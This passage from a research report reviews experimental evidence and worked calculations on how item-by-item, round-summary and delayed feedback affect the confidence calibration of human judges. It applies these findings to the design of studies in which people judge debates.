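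Onkal and Muradoglu reached a more favourable conclusion about outcomes. Their 68 business students forecast the prices of 34 Turkish stocks each week for four weeks, spreading their probabilities over six ranges of price change. Calibration improved between the first and last week even among students who saw only the new prices. But there was no group without feedback, and the market changed from week to week. Onkal and Muradoglu also calculated the score of an imaginary forecaster who always gives all six ranges the same probability. Its calibration error fell from 0.079 to 0.057 without any learning, and the error of the students who saw only prices fell by a similar amount, from 0.061 to 0.035. Students who also received their scores and a comparison of their probabilities with the outcomes improved more, from 0.078 to 0.029, and were the only group whose overall score improved.

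The best result for simple answers comes from medicine. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished. They diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible diagnoses, and then 10 more without feedback. During the first 20, one group learned nothing, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. (The researchers call the right-or-wrong message "performance feedback", but in the terms used here it is outcome feedback.)

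On the last ten X-rays, interns without feedback were right 49% of the time. A right-or-wrong message raised this to 65%, and an explanation to 68%. The two feedback groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not show that explanations helped more than the right-or-wrong message.

Staal and colleagues also report better calibration, with $R^2$ rising from 0.05 without feedback to 0.12 with right-or-wrong messages and 0.19 with explanations. $R^2$ measures how closely confidence and accuracy move together, but it can't detect overconfidence because it would not change if every intern raised her confidence by the same amount. Right-or-wrong messages did best when average confidence is compared with average accuracy. If a rating of 6 out of 10 means 60%, interns were about 8 points overconfident without feedback, 1 point underconfident with right-or-wrong messages and 4 points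 underconfident with explanations. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the interns got better at estimating their confidence or just at reading X-rays. The large gain in accuracy suggests that they had mainly improved at reading X-rays.

They could do so because the same five diagnoses kept coming back. An intern who correctly identified a collapsed lung in the first phase would see the condition again. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) instead gave 69 trainee general practitioners 12 difficult written cases, each with a different illness, and showed half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after every case. Accuracy was 43% with answers and 42% without, and calibration did not differ significantly. On the cases they diagnosed correctly, trainees who saw answers were more underconfident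 than those who didn't. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that these trainees became more cautious about all their diagnoses, including the correct ones, because they saw their mistakes.

Repetition may also explain why showing people the answers helped in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022). People tend to overestimate future inflation, and a few actual figures are enough to reveal an error that always goes in the same direction. The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, and more feedback did not increase it.

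Stone and Opel offer another explanation for the conflicting results, which is that outcomes reduce overconfidence when they give people an accurate impression of how they are doing. In one experiment they cite, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but weren't, and those who saw the answers were no longer overconfident on the next 30. In another, seeing the answers to a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

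Debates fall between the X-rays and the residents' cases. Every story is new, so a judge who learns that the answer was B learns nothing about the next plot. The debaters' tricks may recur, but a judge who learns only that she was wrong has to work out which trick fooled her. An explanation could help more here than it did with X-rays, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Matching the feedback to the fault

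Pilot data can show what a group of judges is getting wrong. If the share correct rises with confidence but stays below it, as in the invented table, the judges need to see their record. If they are right about as often when they say 60% as when they say 90%, the most they can learn from their record is to give the same number every time. They need to learn what separates true answers from false ones, which the researchers can teach them only if they already know it.

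In the juror task, attitude to premarital sex alone was enough to classify about 70% of respondents correctly. Participants working without the equation classified 61% or 62% correctly. Telling them to rely on that one fact could have raised their accuracy by about 8 points, whereas a perfect calibration table would have lowered their confidence to 62% without improving their accuracy.

Stone and Opel recommend combining substantive training with performance feedback, but they did not test the combination. Their results suggest showing judges their record after the lesson, because the lesson makes them overconfident. Sieck and Arkes's results are a reason to show them one before the lesson too, since people who had worked through their own errors made more use of the equation. The second record has to come from new answers, because once judges have learned to spot a clipped quotation, their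 old hit rate at 90% confidence no longer describes them.

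## Feedback after every item

The simplest schedule is to show the judge the correct answer as soon as she has given hers. The researchers don't have to analyze anything first, and she still remembers why she chose her answer. But she can learn very little from a single result about whether her confidence is too high.

A judge who reports 90% confidence on every debate but is right 80% of the time expects to be wrong in one debate out of ten and is actually wrong in one out of five. Over ten debates, she has a 38% chance of getting nine or ten right, in which case she has no reason to think she is overconfident.

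### How many results it takes to notice

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether her 90% is accurate. If it is, the share she gets right in $n$ debates will vary around 90% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}/\sqrt{n} = 0.3/\sqrt{n}$. In fact it varies around 80% with a standard deviation of $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the 90% if her share correct is at least 1.96 standard deviations away from it, using the first standard deviation. For the test to have an 80% chance of catching her, that threshold must lie 0.84 standard deviations above 80%, using the second. The two distances have to add up to the gap of 10 points:

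$$\frac{1.96 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.1, \qquad n = \left(\frac{0.588 + 0.336}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 86 .$$

This calculation assumes that the share of correct answers is normally distributed, which is close enough for numbers of this size. Only answers at 90% count towards the 86, so if she says 90% in one debate out of four, she has to judge about 340 debates.

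She might care less about whether 90% is accurate than about whether 80% would have earned her a better score. On a debate she gets right, her Brier penalty is 0.01 at 90% and would have been 0.04 at 80%, so the lower number would have cost her 0.03. On a debate she gets wrong, it would have saved her $0.81 - 0.64 = 0.17$. Since she is right 80% of the time, her mean gain per debate from saying 80% would be

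$$0.8(-0.03) + 0.2(0.17) = 0.01 .$$

The gain jumps between two values that are 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is $0.20\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.08$, or eight times the mean. To detect it with the same error rates, she needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.08}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 500$$

debates.

One question takes 86 answers and the other 500, though both use the same record of right and wrong, because the second requires detecting a smaller difference. Saying 80% scores better than saying 90% whenever she gets less than 85% right, so to know that 80% would have been the better number, she has to tell her true 80% apart from 85% rather than 90%. Halving the distance quadruples the number of answers needed, and the rest of the increase comes from the first test's smaller standard deviation at 90%.

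Judges don't run significance tests, but they can improve on average without them. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time has been saying 90%, and she now sets her confidence to the share she got right in her last $m$ debates. That share varies around 80% with a variance of $0.16/m$, which is the amount it adds to her expected Brier score compared with always saying 80%. Always saying 90% adds 0.01, so she breaks even at $m = 16$. Using her last ten debates adds 0.016, which is worse than staying at 90%, while using her last fifty adds only 0.003.

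A judge who reacts to each result is in effect using a very small $m$. Suppose she knows that she is right either 80% or 90% of the time and considers both equally likely, so her best estimate is 85%. A wrong answer is twice as likely if the true figure is 80%, so her estimate should fall to about 83% after one mistake, or rise to 85.3% after one right answer. If the true figure is 80% and she drops to 70% because a mistake stung, her estimate for the next debate is 10 points too low, which is as large an error as estimating 90%.

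These numbers apply to a judge learning how often she is right. She can also use a result to work out why she was wrong, and a single debate may be enough for that.

### Hundreds of results on simple visual tasks

Psychologists have mostly tested item-by-item feedback on quick visual judgments, because a participant can make hundreds of them in an hour. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, recruited 518 participants across two experiments, while most earlier studies had 6 to 36.

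In the first experiment, 443 people saw a grid of 49 letters for half a second and decided whether it contained more Xs or more Os. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Then about half of them saw the word "correct" or "wrong", and the others saw nothing. Everyone did this 330 times.

Feedback did not make people better at the task. Their sensitivity, meaning how well they told the two kinds of grid apart, was 1.79 with feedback and 1.80 without. Feedback also did not help them know which of their answers were wrong. Their resolution, which measures this in the same units, was 1.23 with feedback and 1.33 without, and the difference was not significant.

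Feedback changed two habits. Some people favour X and others favour O regardless of what they see, and these preferences were weaker in the group that saw results. The difference was visible after the first 30 grids. That makes sense, because someone who says X too often will find that her X answers are wrong more often than her O answers.

The other habit was how people used the confidence scale. Without feedback, people who were good at the task were no more confident on average than people who were bad at it (the correlation was 0.006). With feedback, the correlation was 0.27. Haddara and Rahnev describe this as better calibration, but even then skill accounted for only about 7% of the variation in average confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't detect overconfidence shared by a whole group, because ratings from 1 to 4 are not probabilities.

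Everyone then did a second task without feedback, deciding whether a grid contained more red or more blue circles. Neither improvement carried over. People had apparently learned something about how they judged Xs and Os, but nothing general about how confident to be. The feedback group did continue to answer faster, by 92 milliseconds on the letters and 47 milliseconds on the circles. Answering faster didn't reduce accuracy here, but a designer who shows results to debate judges should check that they don't start skimming.

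In the second experiment, people judged letters 500 times a day for seven days. Sensitivity improved in both groups, but no more in the group that received feedback. Only 60 people remained after exclusions, too few to test for changes in bias, so the evidence for better calibration comes only from the single-session experiment.

An older and much smaller study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the second experiment of *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994), 20 students judged which of two lines was nearer to, or farther from, a marker on the screen. Each student made 384 judgments and gave their confidence as a percentage. Ten of them learned after each judgment whether they had been right.

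The table gives their averages for judgments with at least 50% confidence. Students used lower numbers when they thought they had just made a mistake. The miscalibration row is the calibration part of the Brier score, so lower is better.

| Measure | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 74.7% | 74.0% |
| Mean confidence | 78.2% | 83.7% |
| Overconfidence | 3.5 points | 9.7 points |
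| Miscalibration | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Resolution | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Resolution was significantly better with feedback, but the difference in calibration was not significant. Baranski and Petrusic attribute the gain in resolution to how students used low confidence ratings. Without feedback, students often gave low ratings to easy comparisons that they nearly always got right, so a low rating was weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

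Feedback looks worse in the overconfidence row partly because errors cancelled out in the group without it. Students without feedback were underconfident by 8 points on the easiest pairs and overconfident by 17 on the hardest. With feedback, average confidence was 5 or 6 points higher at every level of difficulty. This removed the underconfidence on the easiest pairs and increased the overconfidence on the hardest to 22 points. With ten people in each group, the difference in average confidence could well be due to chance.

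Baranski and Petrusic conclude that feedback matters most when people make many mistakes. In their first experiment, a group told to be accurate got 91.5% right and had a resolution of 0.008, while a group under time pressure got 77% right and had a resolution of 0.024. But high accuracy limits resolution, because it leaves few wrong answers to separate from the right ones. As a share of the maximum possible at each accuracy, the two resolutions are closer, at 0.127 and 0.167. Everyone in the experiment also received feedback, so it can't show that feedback caused the difference.

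### Twenty trivia questions and pairs of cities

Judging a debate is more like answering a quiz question than comparing lines, because the judge has to weigh reasons. In *Overconfidence* (Pulford and Colman, 1997), 150 students answered 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, such as what flavour Grand Marnier is. A third of the students got hard questions, a third medium and a third easy. Half of each group heard the correct answer after every question and marked their own answer right or wrong.

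Feedback after every item made no significant difference. Students who heard the answers were underconfident by 5.6 points on average, and those who didn't were underconfident by 3.3. The two groups' accuracy was also about the same, at 53% and 52%. Feedback did not work better at any particular level of difficulty either.

On the hard questions, students were overconfident by 13 points on the first five and 18 on the next five, then almost perfectly calibrated on the last ten. This happened in both groups. Pulford and Colman suggest that students could tell how badly they were doing without hearing the answers, and so supplied their own feedback. That is plausible for trivia, where people often know that they are guessing. However, the researchers do not mention varying the order of the questions. If everyone heard them in the same order, the last ten may have been questions that look as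 hard as they are.

They also conclude that feedback improves calibration when questions are consistently hard, but they count self-monitoring as a kind of feedback. That wording is misleading for a designer deciding whether to reveal answers, because the students who were not told the answers also improved.

Twenty questions were too few for a student to learn much about her own confidence. On the hard questions, students were right 21% of the time and overconfident by 7.5 points. For a student with that accuracy, the share correct in 20 questions has a standard deviation of 9 points, which is larger than the overconfidence she would have to notice.

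Calibration training failed in two large experiments by Martin and Mandel, which makes it harder to blame such failures on small studies. Participants chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and stated their confidence. A control group got no feedback. An outcome feedback group learned after each answer whether they were right and saw their percentage correct after each block, which gave them some pooled evidence. A performance feedback group saw all of this, plus a score for every answer and, after each block, how over- or underconfident they had been overall.

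Neither group's calibration improved. Each experiment had hundreds of participants, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large effect. The only predictor of good calibration was actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. People who scored higher on it were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more from block to block than others did.

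### When people are confidently wrong

The most encouraging result comes from a task people did badly for a reason they could discover. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages. One passage in each pair came from a collection of human writing, and the other was a continuation of the same text by GPT-4o (the May 2024 version). Participants chose the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of them learned which passage was which after each of 17 scored pairs, while the rest saw only a summary of their results at the end.

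People who saw the correct answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback. With feedback, the odds of a correct choice also rose by about 5% from each pair to the next. The group without feedback did not improve.

The difference was largest when people were most certain. Without feedback, people made more mistakes when they were more confident, and they were right less than half the time when they rated their confidence 7. Keeping only this group's most confident verdicts would have discarded the more accurate ones. In the feedback group, confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that feedback stopped higher confidence from going with more mistakes.

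Milička and colleagues trace the errors to false ideas about how AI writes. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was human. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when the more readable passage was the human one. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high, so people relied on readability less. Those without feedback also did better when the AI passage was stiffer than the human one, presumably because they expected AI to write that way. A few of them got nearly every item wrong, which nobody in the feedback group did.

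Average confidence, however, was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without, and did not clearly change during the session. People who saw the answers got better at the task, so more of their confident answers were right. The medical interns reading X-rays showed the same pattern.

### How results change people's opinion of themselves

A judge's view of how good she is overall can differ from her confidence in individual answers, as it did for the students judging jurors. Her overall view matters if she decides when to ask for help, which cases to take on or how hard to try.

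Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, measured this view with a bet. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, switching between two versions of the task marked by different colours. Each version was either easy or difficult, and gave feedback either after every answer or not at all. At the end of each block, they chose one of the two versions, and their bonus depended on how well they did on it. They also rated their ability at both.

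In the first experiment, the 29 participants got 85% right on easy versions and 67% on difficult ones, whether or not they got feedback. But they thought they had done worse without it. They even bet on a difficult version with feedback 28 percentage points more often than on an easy version without it. Participants in two further experiments, with 29 and 46 people, also preferred to bet on tasks with feedback.

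Participants also rated their own ability lower without feedback. A rating carries no risk, so Rouault and colleagues consider it less likely that people preferred feedback just because they like betting on something they know about. But they don't claim to have explained the whole effect. Their mathematical model of how people combine results with their own confidence predicted a smaller preference for feedback than they observed.

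In the third experiment, people stated their confidence on the items without feedback. Their bets followed that confidence, and actual accuracy did not help predict the bets once the researchers controlled for confidence. It seems that people who get no feedback add up how sure they felt each time and treat the total as their record. This works if confidence tracks accuracy. It would mislead the people who were most certain when they were wrong about AI text, because their mistakes would add the most to the total.

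People can also become more overconfident when they get no feedback. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment by Paese and Sniezek in which people predicted the performance of baseball players without ever learning the results. Their confidence rose with practice, but their accuracy did not. Perhaps people who feel more comfortable with a task assume they are getting better at it.

Although full feedback may give people a more realistic view of themselves, truthful feedback on only some of their answers can distort that view. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* (Katyal, Huys and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 230 people in one experiment and 278 in another. Participants played a game in which they compared numbers of berries or remembered sets of fruit. The game adjusted its difficulty to keep everyone at about 71% correct. Occasionally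 an "auditor" appeared and reported truthfully whether the last answer was right. In some blocks the auditor appeared mostly after right answers, and in others mostly after wrong ones.

Participants rated their own performance higher after the mostly positive blocks than after the mostly negative ones, although their accuracy did not change. The difference in ratings was 1.77 standard deviations in both experiments, which is very large for a psychological effect. Feedback had much less effect on confidence in individual answers, which did not differ significantly in the first experiment and was slightly higher with positive feedback in the second.

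The effect also lasted into the next block, where the auditor never appeared. People began that block slightly more confident after positive feedback than after negative, even if they had switched from comparing berries to remembering fruit. By contrast, the better use of the confidence scale that Haddara and Rahnev observed did not carry over when the task switched from letters to circles. People may carry a general feeling of doing well into a new task more easily than an accurate idea of how often they are right.

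Katyal and colleagues designed the experiments to study anxiety and depression. People with more symptoms had lower confidence, and moments of high confidence did less to raise their overall opinion of themselves, but they responded to feedback as much as anyone else. Without feedback, some judges may therefore underrate themselves even when they are doing well, and researchers could correct that by showing them their results.

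Researchers can skew feedback by accident. A project manager who contacts annotators only about their mistakes may convince them that they are bad at the job, even if every message is true. Researchers who can reveal only some of the answers should choose which ones before anyone judges the items, so that the choice cannot depend on whether the judge was right.

### Why the results conflict

The table sets out what changed in each study that compared groups with and without item-by-item results.

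| Study | Task | Results per person | Changed with feedback | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddara and Rahnev, first experiment | More Xs or Os | 330 | Less response bias, closer link between skill and confidence | Sensitivity, resolution |
| Haddara and Rahnev, second experiment | More Xs or Os | 3,500 | No gain found | Sensitivity, resolution |
| Baranski and Petrusic | Distances of lines | 384 | Better resolution | Accuracy, calibration |
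| Pulford and Colman | Trivia | 20 | No gain found | Accuracy, overconfidence |
| Martin and Mandel | City populations | Several blocks, with summaries | No gain found | Calibration |
| Milička and colleagues | Spotting AI text | 17 scored pairs | Higher accuracy, confident answers no longer the worst | Average confidence |

The number of results alone can't explain the pattern. Seventeen results were enough to improve people's judgment of AI text, while 3,500 did not improve their ability to tell Xs from Os. The number needed to expose the particular error matters more. Suppose someone expects to be right 80% of the time but follows a rule that is right only 30% of the time. The formula that gave 86 results for a gap of 10 points gives about six for this gap of 50, although the normal approximation is rough with so few. A false belief about AI writing can produce an error that large, but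 ordinary overconfidence usually produces a smaller one.

But people may not use the results even when they have enough of them. The students who judged jurors without help from an equation were right about 61% of the time, and those who saw no answers were about 15 points overconfident. By the same formula, detecting an error of that size takes about 70 results. Yet students who had seen 120 answers were not significantly less overconfident, presumably because they kept no record of how confident they had been.

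Difficulty explains less than Baranski and Petrusic hoped. Their students got about 74% right and improved their resolution, but people in the seven-day experiment on Xs and Os got about 75% right and didn't improve theirs. This may be because the line task mixed easy and hard comparisons, so students could learn which ones deserved more confidence, while everyone in the seven-day experiment worked at one fixed level of difficulty. The difference may also be due to chance, since one study had ten people in each group. Students got almost four out of five of the hard trivia questions wrong, and hearing the answers still had no significant effect. Their average confidence was 28%, so the mistakes can't have surprised them much.

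Feedback seems to change people's confidence more when it surprises them. Pulford and Colman report that in the experiment with deceptively easy practice questions, the people whose impressions the feedback contradicted most lowered their confidence furthest, and ended up underconfident. People who already knew they were doing badly changed less. This also helps to reconcile the findings on self-estimates. The students judging jurors overrated themselves, and learning the answers lowered their opinion of their record. The people comparing dots seem to have underrated themselves without feedback, and feedback raised their opinion. A designer therefore needs to know whether judges start out overrating or underrating themselves to predict whether feedback will make them more or less confident.

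The type of task matters too. Feedback seems to help more when a judge can recognise a repeated error. Someone who favours X can see when she is about to choose that letter, and someone who thinks AI writes stiffly can notice when she is about to choose a passage for that reason. Learning that Lagos is larger than Lima, however, does not help with the next pair of cities. A split between perception and knowledge doesn't fit the table, because both kinds of task produced gains and failures.

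In Baranski and Petrusic's study, one pair of lines, in one arrangement, misled students so badly that they judged it correctly only 26% of the time while stating 78% confidence. Each student saw that arrangement 32 times, and about six results should have been enough to expose a gap of more than 50 points. Yet the illusion was as strong among students who got feedback as among those who did not. They probably couldn't tell this pair from the others. The two lines differed in distance by about a millimetre, and the arrangement looked much like several that they judged correctly.

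None of these experiments used debates, and much of the comparison is between studies that differed in many other ways, but it gives a rough idea of what a debate judge could learn. Suppose she judges 22 debates, about the average number of sessions per participant in the New York study, and says she is 90% confident each time. If she is right 80% of the time, she will see about four mistakes where she expected two. She won't learn from this that she should say 80%, but if she notices what the four debates had in common, she might learn that she keeps believing the debater who sounds more certain.

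## Feedback after a round or after a delay

Suppose the researchers give this judge no feedback until she has finished all 22 debates, and then show her a summary saying that she gave 90% every time and was right in 18 debates (82%). If she had seen each answer in turn, she would have had to keep count herself to know this.

With a round summary, the judge doesn't have to count her own right and wrong answers. The summary can include a calibration table, and it shows her latest mistake alongside everything she got right.

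### Reacting to one result or to twenty

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time but starts out saying 90%. After each result, she moves her confidence a tenth of the way towards 100% if she was right, or towards 0% if she was wrong. One mistake takes her from 90% to 81%, and a right answer then brings her back to about 83%. Her confidence drifts towards 80% but keeps varying around it, with a long-run standard deviation of 9 points.

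A second judge with the same accuracy sees only the percentage she got right after each round of 20 debates, and moves her confidence halfway towards it. If she is 90% confident and gets 16 out of 20 right, she drops to 85%. Her confidence ends up varying by about 5 points.

To compare them, let $a$ be the fraction of the way a judge moves and $v$ the variance of the result she reacts to, which is 0.16 for a single answer and 0.008 for the share correct in 20. After $k$ adjustments, her confidence adds on average

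$$0.01\,(1-a)^{2k} + \frac{a^2 v\,\bigl(1-(1-a)^{2k}\bigr)}{1-(1-a)^2}$$

to her expected Brier score, compared with saying 80% from the start. The first term is what remains of her original 10-point error. The second is the noise she has picked up by reacting to chance. The table gives the average over 100 debates.

| How the judge adjusts | Added to her mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Never, and says 90% throughout | 0.0100 |
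| A tenth of the way after each result | 0.0085 |
| Halfway after each round of 20 | 0.0046 |
| A fiftieth of the way after each result | 0.0037 |

Reacting strongly to single results is hardly better than ignoring them, and the round summary roughly halves the damage. A judge who sees every result but reacts very little to each one does best. Holding results back gives her no extra information, so a summary can help only by keeping the record or stopping her from overreacting. The fractions here are invented, and real debate judges may react more or less strongly.

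### What a judge loses by waiting

Even a judge who reasons perfectly can be miscalibrated if nobody tells her how she is doing. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that someone who knows the outcomes of all previous events at each assessment should always expect to be calibrated. Without those outcomes, she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent. (The result concerns events that are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order makes no difference to her.)

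Suppose a judge has never judged debates between language models, and thinks she is equally likely to be good at it, with 90% accuracy, or bad at it, with 60%. Her honest confidence in every verdict is 75%. Over many debates she will be right either 90% or 60% of the time, so her confidence will be 15 points off either way. She doesn't see the debates as independent, because being right about one would suggest that she is good at judging and so more likely to be right about the next.

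If a judge learns her first result immediately, she should raise her stated confidence from 75% to 78% if she was right and lower it to 66% if she was wrong. If she has to wait for a summary after ten debates, she says 75% for all ten. She should then say 61% if she got six right, or 87% if she got nine. She catches up at the end of each round, so the delay only harms the verdicts she gives before then. With 100 debates in rounds of 20, she gets four chances to adjust instead of the 99 she would get with immediate feedback, since the last summary comes after she has judged every debate.

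A judge who learns on Friday that she was wrong about Monday's debate may also have forgotten the argument that convinced her, even if she remembers her verdict. If she sees only her hit rates, she can't tell which debates she got wrong. Researchers can help her remember by saving her written explanations and returning them with the correct answers at the end of the round, but this reveals the answers, which a summary of hit rates avoids.

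### Two hundred answers before each summary

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported the best-known success with round feedback in *Training for calibration*. In their first experiment, people completed 11 sessions of 200 probability assessments each and received comprehensive feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the learning came after the first feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

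One reason may be that 200 answers are enough to show a person her error. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the share correct in 200 answers has a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with 9 points in a round of 20. Once she knows that she is 10 points too confident, she can lower her stated confidence in one step. The football forecasters who received calibration feedback also improved in a single step. In a debate study, however, a judge who spent a quarter of an hour on each debate would work for 50 hours before her first summary.

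The training carried over modestly to several related probability tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why. A designer could find such people with a short test and spare them the training.

The trainees improved without ever learning which answers were right, according to a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). It describes the feedback as individual information about calibration after each session. A designer can therefore teach judges about their confidence without revealing the answer key.

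For the follow-up, 16 of the 24 original trainees answered 500 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. Ten of them had finished their training three to six months earlier. The other six had finished a year earlier and had already seen the same questions in training, but never the answers. The researchers dropped one trainee who had apparently misread some instructions, and compared the other 15 with 12 untrained people and with eight experts, including themselves, who had read the research on overconfidence.

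| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Miscalibration | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given at 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share correct at 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the lowest miscalibration. The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, but all eight overcorrected and ended up underconfident. A personal record shows a judge how far to lower her own numbers, which a general warning about overconfidence can't do.

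Training lowered people's confidence overall but did not teach them which questions to be more confident about. The last row measures this by dividing the rise in mean confidence from hard questions to easy ones by the rise in the share correct. A person who adjusts fully to difficulty scores 1. Trained people scored only about 0.3, which was no better than the untrained group.

Their good calibration therefore depends on the difficulty of the test. They got about 67% right on it, the same as in their last round of training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that this match may have been luck. On easier questions they would tend to be underconfident. A debate judge who learns on hard stories that she is right only 75% of the time when she says 90% could likewise be too cautious when the next batch is easy. The researchers also asked the trained people and the experts, but not the untrained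 people, to be as well calibrated as possible, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

### Points after every 27 answers

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, reported that training on one task improved confidence on a quite different one. They recruited 61 people online, who decided which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness to keep everyone at about 75% correct. Over eight training sessions, each participant made 2,160 judgments and received points after every 27.

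Twenty-nine people earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score. The 32 people in the control group earned points for the difficulty level they reached. Everyone also did one session without feedback before the training and one after.

The average calibration score rose in the group rewarded for its confidence ratings and fell in the control group. The rewarded group improved about as much on images they had not trained on, and on a memory task in which they picked out words or shapes they had seen before. Their *metacognitive efficiency*, a measure of resolution that allows for how good a person is at the task, also rose. Accuracy hardly changed, so Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people had become better at judging their own performance.

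But the way they turned ratings into probabilities complicates this. A rating of 1 counted as 0%, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and 4 as 100%. With two images to choose from, a pure guess is right half the time, so someone who rated a guess 1, for "very low confidence", could expect to score 0.50 on it, against 0.72 if she rated it 2 or 3. Whenever she thought she was more likely right than wrong, she could expect a higher score from 3 than from 2. At 75% accuracy, a person with no idea which of her answers were wrong would average 0.81 by always pressing 3, against 0.64 by always pressing 2.

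Average confidence jumped in the first training session and then stayed high. Higher confidence alone would raise the calibration score, so Carpenter and colleagues simulated such a shift. They found that it would lower metacognitive efficiency, but efficiency actually rose. They proposed that people first changed how they used the scale, then gradually learned to reserve high ratings for right answers.

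Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and doubted that the training had done this. Efficiency did not rise significantly more in the trained group than in the control group between the first and last training sessions. Efficiency had already risen between the session before training and the first training session. Confidence had jumped within the first five answers of the first training session.

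People got their first points after 27 answers, so feedback on a round can't have caused that jump. The cause must have come earlier, such as the instructions, the practice items or the prospect of points. Rouy and colleagues suspected two changes that the researchers made when training began. The researchers started rewarding confidence ratings, and they explained that the scale ran from certainly wrong to certainly right. Rouy and colleagues suggested that this could raise efficiency without any new insight, because people who stop using the lower half of a four-point scale have only two levels to keep apart, which may be easier to do consistently.

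They then ran their own version with rewards and a 50% to 100% scale in every session. Efficiency did not improve, and their statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect by about six to one. Confidence was as high as in the original trained group, so they suspected the rewards more than the scale, though they urged caution.

The replication has its own weaknesses. Of the 69 people who completed the first session, only 18 remained in the analysis. Eleven dropped out, and the researchers excluded another 40, mostly because of technical problems, misunderstood tasks or accuracy that was too low or too high. They had committed in advance to stop recruiting once the evidence passed a threshold, which it did at the first check. They compared the 18 participants with the control group from the original study instead of recruiting a new one. Efficiency also started somewhat higher than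 in the original trained group, so there may have been little room to improve. Because the replication tested efficiency, it doesn't rule out that round scores can improve calibration by changing how people use the scale, a change the researchers say can be useful.

To measure whether round summaries help judges, researchers should explain what 50% means and start any bonus before they take the first measurement. If judges get a new explanation of the scale and a new bonus along with their first summary, their confidence may change before they read the summary.

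### Waiting a week to show the answers

Research on learning makes a stronger case for delay, though mostly for a different purpose. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* describes two experiments in an upper-level engineering course. Students did weekly homework and got feedback either right after the deadline or a week later. Those who waited did better on later exams, which contained new problems about the same concepts, but they said they had benefited most from immediate feedback.

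Even the "immediate" group waited until the deadline, so the course compared feedback after a round with feedback a week later. Nobody saw a result after each answer. In a study with human judges, the equivalent choice would be between sending results on Friday evening and sending them the following Friday.

Other classroom results are less favourable. Pharmer (2026) reviews this literature in *Timing Is Everything* and describes a study by Fyfe and colleagues across 38 classes, in which the timing of feedback had no effect on course assessments. An older meta-analysis by Kulik and Kulik found that delay often helped in the laboratory but immediate feedback did better in classrooms. Researchers have also used "delayed" to mean anything from the end of a test to several days later, which makes the findings hard to combine.

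Delayed feedback may help partly because it comes closer to the test. If everyone takes the test on Friday, a student who gets feedback on Thursday has had less time to forget it than one who got it on Monday. Pharmer describes two experiments in which Metcalfe and colleagues kept the time between feedback and test the same. Schoolchildren still learned more vocabulary with delayed feedback, but college students did equally well with immediate or delayed feedback.

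Delay itself may also help. A student who sees the answer later has to recall the question, and that effort may strengthen her memory. Seeing the material on two separate occasions may strengthen it too.

A debate judge can't use most of this, because every story she judges is new. Even if she remembered every answer from the last round, she might still not know how often she is right when she says she is 90% sure.

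Better memory doesn't guarantee good calibration, even on repeated questions. If a student goes from 80% correct to 92%, she will be well calibrated only if her confidence also ends up at about 92%. If her confidence rises from 80% to 100%, she goes from perfectly calibrated to 8 points overconfident, even though she has learned more.

The engineering exams are more relevant because students had to apply old concepts to new problems. A judge who gets an explanation of how a debater misled her also has to apply it to a new story. Waiting a few days for that explanation might help her use it, but the engineering course doesn't show that the delay would improve her confidence judgments.

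### After each answer or after all six

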